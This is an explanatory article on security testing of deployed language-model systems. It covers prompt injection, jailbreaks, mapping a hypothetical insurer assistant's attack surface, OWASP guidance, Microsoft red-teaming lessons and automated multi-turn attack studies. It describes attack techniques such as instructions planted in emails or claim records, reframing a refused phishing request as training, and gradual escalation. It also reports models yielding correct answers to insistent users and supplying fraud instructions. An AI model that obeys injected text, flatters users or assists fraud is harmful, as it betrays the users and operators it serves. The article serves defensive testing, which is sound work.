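# Security testing of deployed language models: mapping interactions, simulating attacks and retesting after updates

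## What is being tested when a deployed language model is tested for security?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to compute what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service assistants, search tools, coding aids and agents that send messages or place orders for a user. Security testers attack these products to find out what an outsider could make them disclose or do. Much of this work resembles testing ordinary software, and most of the differences come from how a language model handles its input.

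### One stream of text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

A chat is the same process with some formatting. According to *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's developer documentation, software turns the list of messages into a single token sequence, with marker tokens that show where each message begins and who sent it. The operator's instructions usually come first, then the conversation so far, then a marker that opens the model's next reply. If a developer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Models learn these markers in training,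 and two chat models built on the same base model can use different ones.

Operators want the parts of this sequence to carry different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's messages, and material from outside, such as a web page, should inform the reply but never be treated as instructions. But the markers that distinguish these parts are in the same stream as everything else, and only training inclines the model to respect them.

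Ye and colleagues tested how well that training holds. They built classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role's markers surround a passage. They trained the classifiers on the same passages in every role, so the classifiers could not rely on wording. When they then applied the classifiers to text written in the style of one role but marked as another, the classifiers usually assigned it to the role that matched its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least of this confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

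Older systems also mixed commands with data. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares the problem to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switches. A redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares the flaw in language models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects a name or a number.

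In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. People who make the comparison agree with David C about the cause but disagree about how far the likeness helps. A programmer can stop SQL injection by passing values to the database separately, so that the database engine can never treat them as commands. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that designers should limit the damage it can do. This matters to testers because the right repair can eliminate a SQL injection flaw, whereas a repair to a language model usually only makes the attack less likely to work.

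### The model and the deployed system

Users usually interact with a deployed system rather than a model alone. The system includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and serving software. For example, a furniture retailer might have a support assistant on its website. The retailer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the customer's text and is usually hidden from the customer. To answer questions about deliveries and returns, the assistant uses retrieval, in which software searches the retailer's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The assistant also has tools, which are functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund" that the model calls by writing a request that other software carries out. A model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, reading each result before choosing the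 next step, is an agent. Guardrails are filters or classifiers outside the model that block or alter the system's inputs, outputs or actions. The retailer may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps the retailer's own past support conversations.

These surroundings largely determine how much harm an attack can do. The same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*). Some weaknesses have nothing to do with the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing product at Microsoft in which an outdated component let an attacker reach internal resources with a specially made video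 file, a flaw that questioning the model would not have revealed.

Testing the bare model can also overstate the risk, since an attack that works on it may fail against the retailer's input filter. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community security project, therefore tells testers to send attacks through the system's interface, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as in production.

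### Injections and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it to the model, which is a direct injection, or plant it in material the model will later read, which is an indirect injection and can be done without needing access to the system. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The furniture retailer would face the same risk from product reviews if its assistant summarised them. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user, with the attacker targeting the user's private data or trust in the answers.

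A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. For Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, a jailbreak breaks a safety policy, while an injection gets the model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The action that results from an injection may look ordinary. If a planted review makes the retailer's assistant issue a refund, every word the assistant writes could be polite and lawful, and a test that checked only for offensive or dangerous text would miss the attack.

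### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

A conventional test case pairs an input with an expected result. Testers expect a program that passes to keep passing unless someone changes the code. Language models depart from this pattern in several ways.

The same input can produce different outputs. The serving software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, when the software should always pick the most likely token. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the server processes requests in batches, whose size changes with the load from other customers. Batch size affects the rounding in the arithmetic,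 and a tiny difference early in a reply can change the rest of it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output.

This variation affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, though Larsen attributes some of that to inconsistent labelling. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large commercial ones. The requests were also undisguised.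 A tester who sees an attack refused once learns little about whether it would be refused again.

Testers of ordinary software cannot try every possible input, so they sort inputs into classes that the code must treat alike. If a form rejects one impossible date, for example, it should reject the others. A language model, however, is not guaranteed to treat two sentences with the same meaning alike. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists an injection because it correctly identifies the text as outside material and one that resists only because the wording resembles attacks from its training. In the second case, a new wording may get through, and testing only with familiar attacks will not show which case applies.

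A theoretical result also supports this pessimism. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

Finally, behaviour can change even when the operator's code does not. Many companies use a model that runs on somebody else's servers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, offers names ending in "latest" that switch to a new version as soon as the developer releases one. The retailer's program would keep working, but it would be using a different model. Editing the returns policy in the document store also changes what enters the stream. Attackers' methods improve too, which is one reason NIST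 describes an evaluation as a measurement at one moment and recommends continuing to evaluate after release.

"Model-aware" describes testing that allows for all this by repeating attacks, varying them, and running them again when something may have changed. Some vendors use the term as a label, but it is not an established standard, and their definitions differ, according to NHIMG's *Model-Aware Security*, an industry glossary entry.

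### Penetration tests, red teaming and benchmarks

This kind of testing has several names, which are easiest to tell apart by the question the tester wants to answer.

A penetration test checks whether an intruder can break into the system through flaws in its software or configuration, and how far the intruder could get. The outdated video component at Microsoft is a typical finding. OWASP AI Exchange treats penetration testing as a separate strategy from attacks on the model's behaviour, and recommends combining the two for agents.

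Red teaming has a wider scope. Testers try to find out what a particular kind of person could cause the system to do in the setting where people will use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm and working backwards to how an attacker might cause it. Their team at Microsoft also plays the part of users with no bad intent, such as someone in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. Red teaming takes a lot of human effort, but it can uncover kinds of harm that nobody had listed beforehand.

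A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies. It is easy to repeat and lets testers compare models on harms that its designers already had in mind. But the furniture retailer can learn almost nothing from a good score about whether a customer can talk its assistant into a refund.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "red teaming" to mean adversarial testing in general, and notes that red teaming once produced mainly descriptions of weaknesses but now often produces numbers.

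The commonest of those numbers is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a string search, or another language model. If the retailer's testers make 200 attempts to obtain an improper refund and the judge counts 14 successes, the ASR is 7%. This figure depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed for each, and what the judge accepted as a success, so two rates may not be comparable even if both are called ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one jailbreak method scoring 65% and another 40% on the same system. The scores alone show that the judge recorded more successes for the first method, but not that it is the better method.

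### The five steps

Published guides divide the work differently, but testing a deployed system essentially involves five steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one.

1. Map the system. The tester finds every interaction point, meaning any place where outside text or data can reach the model or where its output reaches a person or another program. For the retailer these include the chat box, the document store, the product reviews and the refund tool. The result is a list of routes in and out, with the harm that could follow from each.

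2. Attack it. For each route the tester prepares attack sequences, which are one or more malicious inputs sent in order, where a later input may depend on the earlier replies. The tester runs each sequence several times and keeps a full record of inputs, replies and tool calls.

3. Judge the outputs. A judge goes through those records for leaks of confidential information, forbidden content and unwanted actions. This turns a pile of transcripts into success rates and a set of confirmed failures that somebody can reproduce.

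4. Test the guardrails. The tester takes the confirmed failures, along with reworded versions of them, and finds out which ones the filters stop. Harmless requests go through as well, because a filter that blocks honest customers has failed in another way. The outcome is a record of what each guardrail catches, misses and wrongly blocks.

5. Retest after a change. The attacks and harmless requests from the earlier steps become a regression suite, a fixed set of cases to run again whenever the model, system prompt, documents, tools or filters change. The tester compares the new results with the old ones to find behaviour that was acceptable before the change and no longer is. If the change has opened a new route to the model, as it would if the retailer let customers upload photographs of damaged furniture, the tester adds it to the map and attacks that route too.

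## Where can an attacker reach the model?

In many products, the chat box supplies only a small part of the text that reaches the model. The tester's map therefore has to cover every source of text and record who can write to each one and what an attacker could achieve through it.

### Drawing the map

The list of inputs includes what users send (chat messages, uploaded files and images) and what software fetches for the model, such as emails, web pages, retrieved documents, replies from tools and messages from other agents. In systems with stored memory, it also includes notes saved from earlier conversations and added to later ones. Each format needs its own entry. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the same kind of request was written across an image.

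Developers' design documents are a reasonable place to start listing the sources of the model's input, but they may be out of date. The tester can check the list by recording the model's full input for a few dozen ordinary requests and tracing every passage to a listed source. If a passage can't be traced to one, the list is incomplete.

An attacker can also exploit the model's outputs and whatever processes them. A person may read the reply, but a browser may first turn parts of it into links and images, and other software may treat it as a tool request or a database entry. A program can execute a line of markup that looks meaningless to a reader.

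For each input, the tester then asks who can write the text. This may not be whoever owns the place where it is stored, since a company's own database may contain text written by its customers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by what they control. Some can only send prompts, while others control a web page, PDF or support ticket that the system will later read. Suppliers may be able to tamper with model files or plug-ins, and insiders may have access to prompts and logs. An attacker can move between these positions, for example by starting as an ordinary user, planting text on a public page, and using the agent's response to gain further access.

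The tester also records what the model can read, including the system prompt, and what its tools can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise assuming that outsiders may recover the system prompt, so a leak matters little if the prompt contains only general guidance but a great deal if it contains a password. For every limit on a tool, the tester notes whether software enforces it or whether it is only an instruction in the system prompt. OWASP AI Exchange warns that limits set only in the prompt do not hold against prompt injection.

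Finally, the tester traces the paths from each untrusted source to every privileged action, meaning one the attacker could not take directly, such as reading another person's records. These paths can be long. In one Microsoft operation, testers used injections in a language with little training data to find the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester who examined each step alone could easily have rated them all as minor.

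### An insurer's support assistant

Suppose an insurer runs a support assistant. Customers can chat with it after logging in to the website, or email a support address, where it reads each message and any attachments and replies. It answers questions using passages retrieved from the insurer's policy documents. It has one tool that looks up claims and another that opens tickets for staff, including the team that pays claims. The software also saves a short summary of each customer's conversations for use in later ones.

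The assistant cannot browse the web, approve claims or pay out money. But its claims tool uses a database account that can read every customer's claims. Only the system prompt restricts the model to the current customer's claims.

| Interaction point | Who controls it | Worst outcome | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any customer with a login | The assistant reveals other customers' claims | Ask for other people's claims, in single messages and in long conversations, and check which records the tool returned |
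| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant sends a stranger the details of a claim | Send emails with planted instructions to a test mailbox, and check every lookup, reply and ticket |
| Email attachments | Anyone who knows the address | As for email, or a malicious file takes over the software that extracts the text | Plant instructions in PDFs and photographs; separately, give the extraction software malformed files |
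| Policy documents | Staff who can edit the document store | Every customer who asks about a subject gets the attacker's answer | Add a test document by the normal editing route, confirm that retrieval finds it, then see whether the model obeys it |
| Claim records | Claimants and repair firms, who fill in the free-text fields | A repair firm's note makes the assistant open a false ticket when the customer asks about the claim | Put a test instruction in a claim description, then ask about that claim |
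| Saved summaries | Customers, through earlier chats and emails | A successful attack carries over into later conversations | Plant an instruction in one conversation, start another, and look for its effects |
| Claims tool | The model, and so anyone who can steer it | Disclosure of many customers' claims | Send requests for other customers' claims straight to the tool, without the model |
| Tickets | The model writes them; staff read them and act | Staff pay a claim into the attacker's bank account | Try to get false payment details into a ticket, and check whether staff can see where the details came from |
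| Chat and email replies | The model writes them; the customer's browser or mail program displays them | A customer follows a malicious link sent by their own insurer | Get the assistant to output a harmless test link and some markup, and check how they display |

The row for claim records is the easiest to overlook. A repair firm wrote some of the text in these records, but a developer might reasonably trust them because they come from the insurer's own database through its own tool.

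### From the map to a test plan

The insurer will not have time to test every route equally. It can set priorities simply by scoring each route for access and harm, then multiplying the two scores. Access scores 3 if anyone can write to the source, 2 if only customers or business partners can, and 1 if only staff can. Harm scores 3 for lost money or damage to many customers, 2 for damage to one customer, and 1 for embarrassment.

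| Order | Route | Access | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email or attachment → claims tool → reply | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | Email or attachment → ticket → payments team | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Chat → claims tool → reply | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Claim record → ticket → payments team | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Chat → saved summary → later conversation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | Policy document → reply | 1 | 3 | 3 |

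The scores are rough judgements, and their products are useful only for sorting. The insurer gives chat a 2 for access because an attacker would first need a customer's login. OWASP AI Exchange is stricter. It advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and to rate likelihood as high wherever attackers have direct access to the input. On that advice, chat would score 3, and its route to the claims tool would tie with the two email routes. For an indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether the attacker can get the material into the system unnoticed. OWASP AI Exchange treats a finding as worse if it involves action without human approval, effects that persist across sessions, or irreversible harm. The table therefore puts the claims lookup ahead of the ticket, despite their equal scores, because staff handle the ticket and might notice something odd, while nobody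 checks the email reply before it goes out.

Multiplying the scores also ranks the policy documents last, although a poisoned document could mislead every customer. OWASP AI Exchange cautions against dismissing rare but severe outcomes. The insurer could test every route with a harm score of 3 before release, and use the total only to set the order of testing and the number of attempts.

The insurer should first test the claims tool by sending requests directly to it, because this takes little effort and the result does not depend on the model's random choices. If the tool returns any claim on request, every route to the tool shares that flaw, and ordinary code can fix it. Once the tool accepts only requests for the logged-in customer's claims, even a successful chat injection cannot reach anyone else's. This fix is harder to apply to email, because the software has to infer who the customer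 is from the sender's address, which a fraudster can forge.

Testers can check retrieval in the same way. OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the search index with different users' credentials and counting any unauthorised passage returned as a failure, even if the model does not repeat it. If the insurer's document store also held confidential guidance for claims handlers, this test would show whether a customer's question could retrieve it.

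### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for assistants built into other software). So about three quarters were applications built around a model, like the insurer's.

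Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each threat using five components. Applied to the insurer's top-ranked route, they would be:

- System: the whole product under test, including the mailbox and the claims tool.
- Actor: the person the testers imitate, in this case a fraudster who knows a customer's name.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the attacker's methods, from the general stage of the attack down to the steps needed to reproduce it. Here the method is an instruction planted in an email.
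- Weakness: whatever makes the attack possible. The insurer has two weaknesses, a model that may obey an email and a database account with too much access.
- Impact: the disclosure of a customer's claim.

The team matches the methods, where possible, to entries in MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques. Listing weaknesses separately from impact helps whoever repairs the system. If the insurer only trained its model to resist that particular email, the next attacker could still use the excessive access.

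One of the team's eight lessons from this work is that simple attacks deserve priority. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which optimise a malicious input using the model's internal calculations. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Microsoft's testers found that handwritten attacks often worked just as well and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages suspected of being designed to fool a phishing detector, in which the attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The insurer's testers should therefore try plainly written emails before spending weeks on optimisation.

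The evidence for this lesson is the team's experience and a few case studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare the two approaches on the same products, so their account cannot establish how many additional flaws a more elaborate search would have found.

Another lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks as well as introducing new ones. The insurer's attachment reader closely resembles the outdated video component described earlier, since it has to open files from strangers before the model processes them. Microsoft's team still looks for leaked credentials and ways to run an attacker's code on the company's machines, which were security problems long before language models.

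The team also advises fitting the tests to the model and its use. Hiding instructions in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, would waste the testers' time if a small model can't read it, as may be the case. Greater ability can also create weaknesses. Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may have made them easier to jailbreak. The use matters because the same model poses much more risk when summarising patient records than when helping somebody write a story.

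As the number of products grew, testing them entirely by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates parts of the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human judgement essential, partly because harmful content is common but difficult to measure.

### What OWASP's documents cover

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its relevant publications are a ranked list of risks, a catalogue of tests, and the AI Exchange's chapter on testing.

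The list is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, whose third version came out on August 4, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The next six are risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context and weaknesses in embeddings (the lists of numbers that search software uses to compare passages). Improper output handling is tenth. Many of these risks correspond to rows in the insurer's map. Improper output handling, for example, covers what happens when a browser displays the assistant's markup.

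The list also helps identify omissions in the insurer's map. Unbounded consumption means letting somebody use the model so heavily that the service fails or the bill becomes ruinous. The map doesn't include this outcome, although anyone could send the support address ten thousand long emails. The insurer should add it, along with the suppliers of the model and the software around it, which are also missing.

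For its 2026 top ten of LLM risks, OWASP combined its members' votes with data on real incidents for the first time. Invicti, a security company, puts the number of incidents at 7,714 in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or victims failed to recognise it.

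Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. The insurer's claims tool is a textbook example.

The *AI Testing Guide*, whose first version OWASP (2025) released in November 2025, provides repeatable test cases for four layers of a system. OWASP's repository for the guide lists 32 test cases: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. Some test for indirect prompt injection, disclosure of the system prompt, and plugins that exceed their boundaries. The guide covers trustworthiness in general, so it also has tests for bias, hallucination and explainability, and a team with a week to look for security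 flaws would have to select from it. The first version refers to the 2025 edition of the Top 10, so it does not reflect the new rankings.

The AI Exchange's chapter is the closest of the three to the mapping procedure above. It calls for listing every agent, tool, data source and external input before testing starts, then running injection tests on each input. It also divides a retrieval system into five layers, from the software that takes in documents to the software that displays the answer. One easily forgotten test is to delete or restrict a document and confirm that it also disappears from the search index and any temporary copies. Without that check, the insurer's assistant could keep quoting a policy the company had withdrawn. Another is to forge a document's author or date and see whether the system treats the document as more reliable.

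A team could use the AI Exchange to draw the map, take test cases from the guide, and then use the Top 10 to check for anything missed. It is unknown whether this would uncover more faults than an experienced tester working without the documents. OWASP's incident data are evidence of which risks occur, not of how well testers perform. There appears to be no published trial in which separate teams tested the same system with planted flaws and only some of them followed the guidance. For now, the argument for using these documents is that they are free and include things people forget.

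### Reporting what nobody tested

Suppose the insurer's testers make 200 attempts through the chat box and none succeeds. They have no test mailbox, so they don't test email. Their attack success rate is 0%, which would be the same if the assistant had no email address. A manager who saw only that figure could approve the release even though email, its most exposed route, was never tested.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends deciding on minimum coverage before testing begins and reporting whatever remains untested, because "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". A summary such as "eight of nine interaction points tested" is not enough, because the ninth may be the one that any stranger can write to. The report should name each gap, the reason for it, its worst outcome from the map, and the person who decided what to do about it. For email, the entry might record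 that the testers had no mailbox, that a stranger might obtain claim details, and that the head of claims switched off automatic replies until somebody could test them.

A test that covers only part of an attack may not show how the deployed system would respond. If testers paste a malicious email into the chat box, they bypass the mail filter, the text extraction and any labels the software puts around an email, so the attack may succeed more or less often than it would in real use. Testing with a document written to rank first in every search reveals little about the risk from a document that the system retrieves only occasionally. A model that resists attacks in single messages may still fail over a long conversation, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the two separately.

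A broken test environment can also hide a gap. If the ticket tool is offline, every attempt to open a false ticket will fail, and the assistant will look secure. The testers should first confirm that the assistant can open a ticket for an honest customer. If it can't, they should mark the route as untested.

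## How are malicious input sequences simulated, and how often do they succeed?

Once testers have mapped the routes into a system, they can take attacks from a fixed library, have another language model write them, or ask people to invent them. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 99%. Some of that spread is due to differences between models, but much of it comes from how many turns the attackers had, what help they received, and what the testers counted as one attempt.

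### Libraries, attacker models and people

A fixed library is a stored set of attacks that a program sends to the target one after another. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, works mainly this way, sending groups of prepared probes and passing the replies to detectors that look for signs of failure. Libraries take few resources to run, and they let a tester send identical attacks to two versions of a system. But the attacks have to suit the product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a bank's chatbot, where probes unrelated to banking could produce a misleading success rate.

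Libraries of stored test conversations also become outdated. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a user insisted it was wrong. They used 73 stored conversations from a benchmark published in February 2024. One model, Mistral 0.3, failed 20.6% of the time. Of four other models, three never failed and one failed in 1.4% of cases. Huang and colleagues then trained a small attacker model by rewarding it whenever the target gave in. With the better of two versions, the five models failed between 21% and 58% of the time. The newer models still had the weakness, although the stored conversations rarely exposed it.

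The attacker had trained on the same 73 questions, so its results are somewhat inflated. On a second task, which checked whether a model forgot a preference the user had mentioned earlier, the stored test cases beat the trained attacker on three of the five models. That test had only 20 cases, so the margin is uncertain.

An attacker model can produce adaptive attacks, which it revises based on how the target responds. But Huang and colleagues found that their attackers tended to converge on whichever single pattern worked best, so a tester might learn a lot about one flaw but miss the others. Training several attackers on different examples produced more variety, though some of the resulting patterns rarely worked.

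Human testers are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. But they can invent kinds of attack that are missing from both the library and the attacker model's training. Two public competitions, described below, each collected thousands of successful attacks from human testers.

### The automated loop

An automated attack on a conversation usually runs as follows.

1. The attacker model receives the goal and the conversation so far. After t turns, the history is H_t = {(q1,a1),...,(qt,at)}, where each q is a message from the attacker and each a is the target's reply.
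2. The attacker writes the next message.
3. The target replies, with the whole conversation in its input.
4. A judge scores the reply against a rule fixed beforehand.
5. If the reply counts as a success, the run ends. Otherwise the software adds the new pair to the history and starts another turn, until it reaches the turn limit.

PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft's red team, manages simulated attack conversations. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) extended it with a score for every turn and a panel of three judges.

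Designers have to decide whether the attacker receives the judge's verdict. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, pass it on. They write the next message as

q_{t+1} = A(r, H_t, φ_t)

where A is the attacker model, r is the category of harm it is aiming for, and φ_t is the judges' explanation of how they scored the last reply. In ADVERSA, the attacker receives only the target's replies. That is closer to the position of an outsider, who can read an answer but not the tester's score sheet. Feedback makes for a more thorough search, so a team looking for faults to repair would probably want it.

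The turn limit has a direct effect on the result. Let p_t be the chance that turn t succeeds in a run that has not succeeded before. The share of runs that succeed by turn T is then

S(T) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_T)

This share can never fall as the number of turns, T, grows, so a system with a 90% attack success rate after ten turns may be more resistant than one with a 60% rate after a single turn.

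Stopping at the first success saves money, but it hides whether the target would have later revealed something worse. It also leaves runs of different lengths, so the success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per conversation or per reply. In ADVERSA, attacks succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations (27%), but the judges scored about 112 replies across all 15, so the rate per reply was less than 4%.

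A target model can look secure because the model attacking it performs poorly. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks because of its own safety training. Each refusal uses up a turn without sending the target an attack. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,700 examples of adversarial prompts. The fine-tuned model still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

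The attacker had another fault in early trials, which allowed up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns it began to copy the target's polite tone and lose track of its goal, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the target had resisted attack for 30 turns. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to copy the target's tone. Testers who use such a loop should read some of the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies.

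### What a conversation can do that one message cannot

An attacker can use a refusal to revise the next request. In one ADVERSA conversation, GPT-5.2 flatly refused to write a phishing email. The attacker then presented the request as part of a security-awareness exercise, and the model supplied detailed content. A single-message test would have recorded only the refusal.

The input includes the target's own earlier replies, so an attacker can begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards a forbidden request, which then looks like a small step from the earlier conversation. Dimino and colleagues cite Crescendo, a published method that works this way. An attacker can also split a request across several messages, none of which would seem worth refusing on its own.

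Some failures can occur only over several messages. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B correctly named the winner of a 2021 tennis final and kept to that answer when the simulated user first complained. After a second, angrier complaint, it apologised and named a different player.

More turns do not always help the attacker, however. When Huang and colleagues let their attacker write two messages instead of one, it succeeded more often on all five models in tests of whether the model forgets a preference, but its jailbreak success rate fell on four of them, including from 96% to 30% on Qwen3-14B. They suspect that a longer sequence makes it harder to determine during training which message earned the reward. If so, the drop occurred because the attacker was harder to train, and is not evidence that the target is safer in long conversations.

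Testing only with single messages can also produce a misleading ranking of models. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same commercial models differently.

### Two studies of longer attacks

ADVERSA tested three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) on five harmful goals, with one conversation of up to ten turns for each model and goal. Three judges scored every reply from 1, a refusal, to 5, a complete and usable answer. A conversation counted as a success if at least two judges gave the same reply 4 or more.

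Of the four successes, three came on the first turn and one on the second. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied early and settled at 1 or 2 by turns six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets may have detected the hostile intent and become more resistant. The attacker may equally have had no new approaches left, since it was trained only on single messages. One conversation per pair is too few to rank the three models, and Owiredu-Ashley does not try to. A planned experiment with 6,000 conversations was too expensive to run.

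Dimino and colleagues ran a larger test and got very different results. They wrote 989 prompts about financial misconduct, including market manipulation, money laundering and insurance fraud, and sent them to nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success if at least two of three judges labelled it as usable instructions for wrongdoing. When the first message failed, an attacker based on DeepSeek-V3.2 continued the conversation for up to five turns in total.

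The first message succeeded between 53.3% and 91.7% of the time, depending on the model. By the fifth turn, the range was 80.1% to 99.5%. Changing the temperature had much less effect, shifting the single-message rates by at most about five percentage points.

These rates are cumulative, so they could only rise or stay level. The success rate among only the prompts that had not yet succeeded shows how well the later turns worked. The table gives this rate for the two models that best resisted the first message.

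| Model and measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, success so far | 53.3% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, success among remaining prompts | 53% | 49% | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, success so far | 59.4% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, success among remaining prompts | 59% | 14% | 21% | 16% | 15% |

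Nemotron resisted attacks better than Qwen on the first message. But each further turn succeeded in a third to a half of the cases where Nemotron had not yet failed, and by the end it was much less resistant than Qwen. A buyer who compared only the single-message rates would have chosen the wrong model for a conversational system.

Several features of the study push its rates up. The system prompt told each target to play an expert on financial crime who explains schemes frankly and without moral judgement, an instruction a bank would not give its assistant. The judges also read any intermediate reasoning the model produced, so harmful detail could count even if it was missing from the final answer. The study had no comparison with an attacker that sent five unrelated messages, so some of the increase may come from having more tries and not from the conversation itself. However, the first-turn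 rates alone suggest that these models are poor at recognising fraud when a request for it sounds professional.

Later turns therefore added almost nothing to attack success in ADVERSA but a great deal in the financial study. The studies differ in their targets, attackers, goals, system prompts and use of feedback, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time to find out which matters most.

### The competition of 2025

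Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

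Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and a policy the agent was supposed to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to make it disclose someone else's. Participants did not know which model they were attacking but could converse with it over several messages, and every model failed repeatedly. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts from the British and American AI safety institutes handled appeals.

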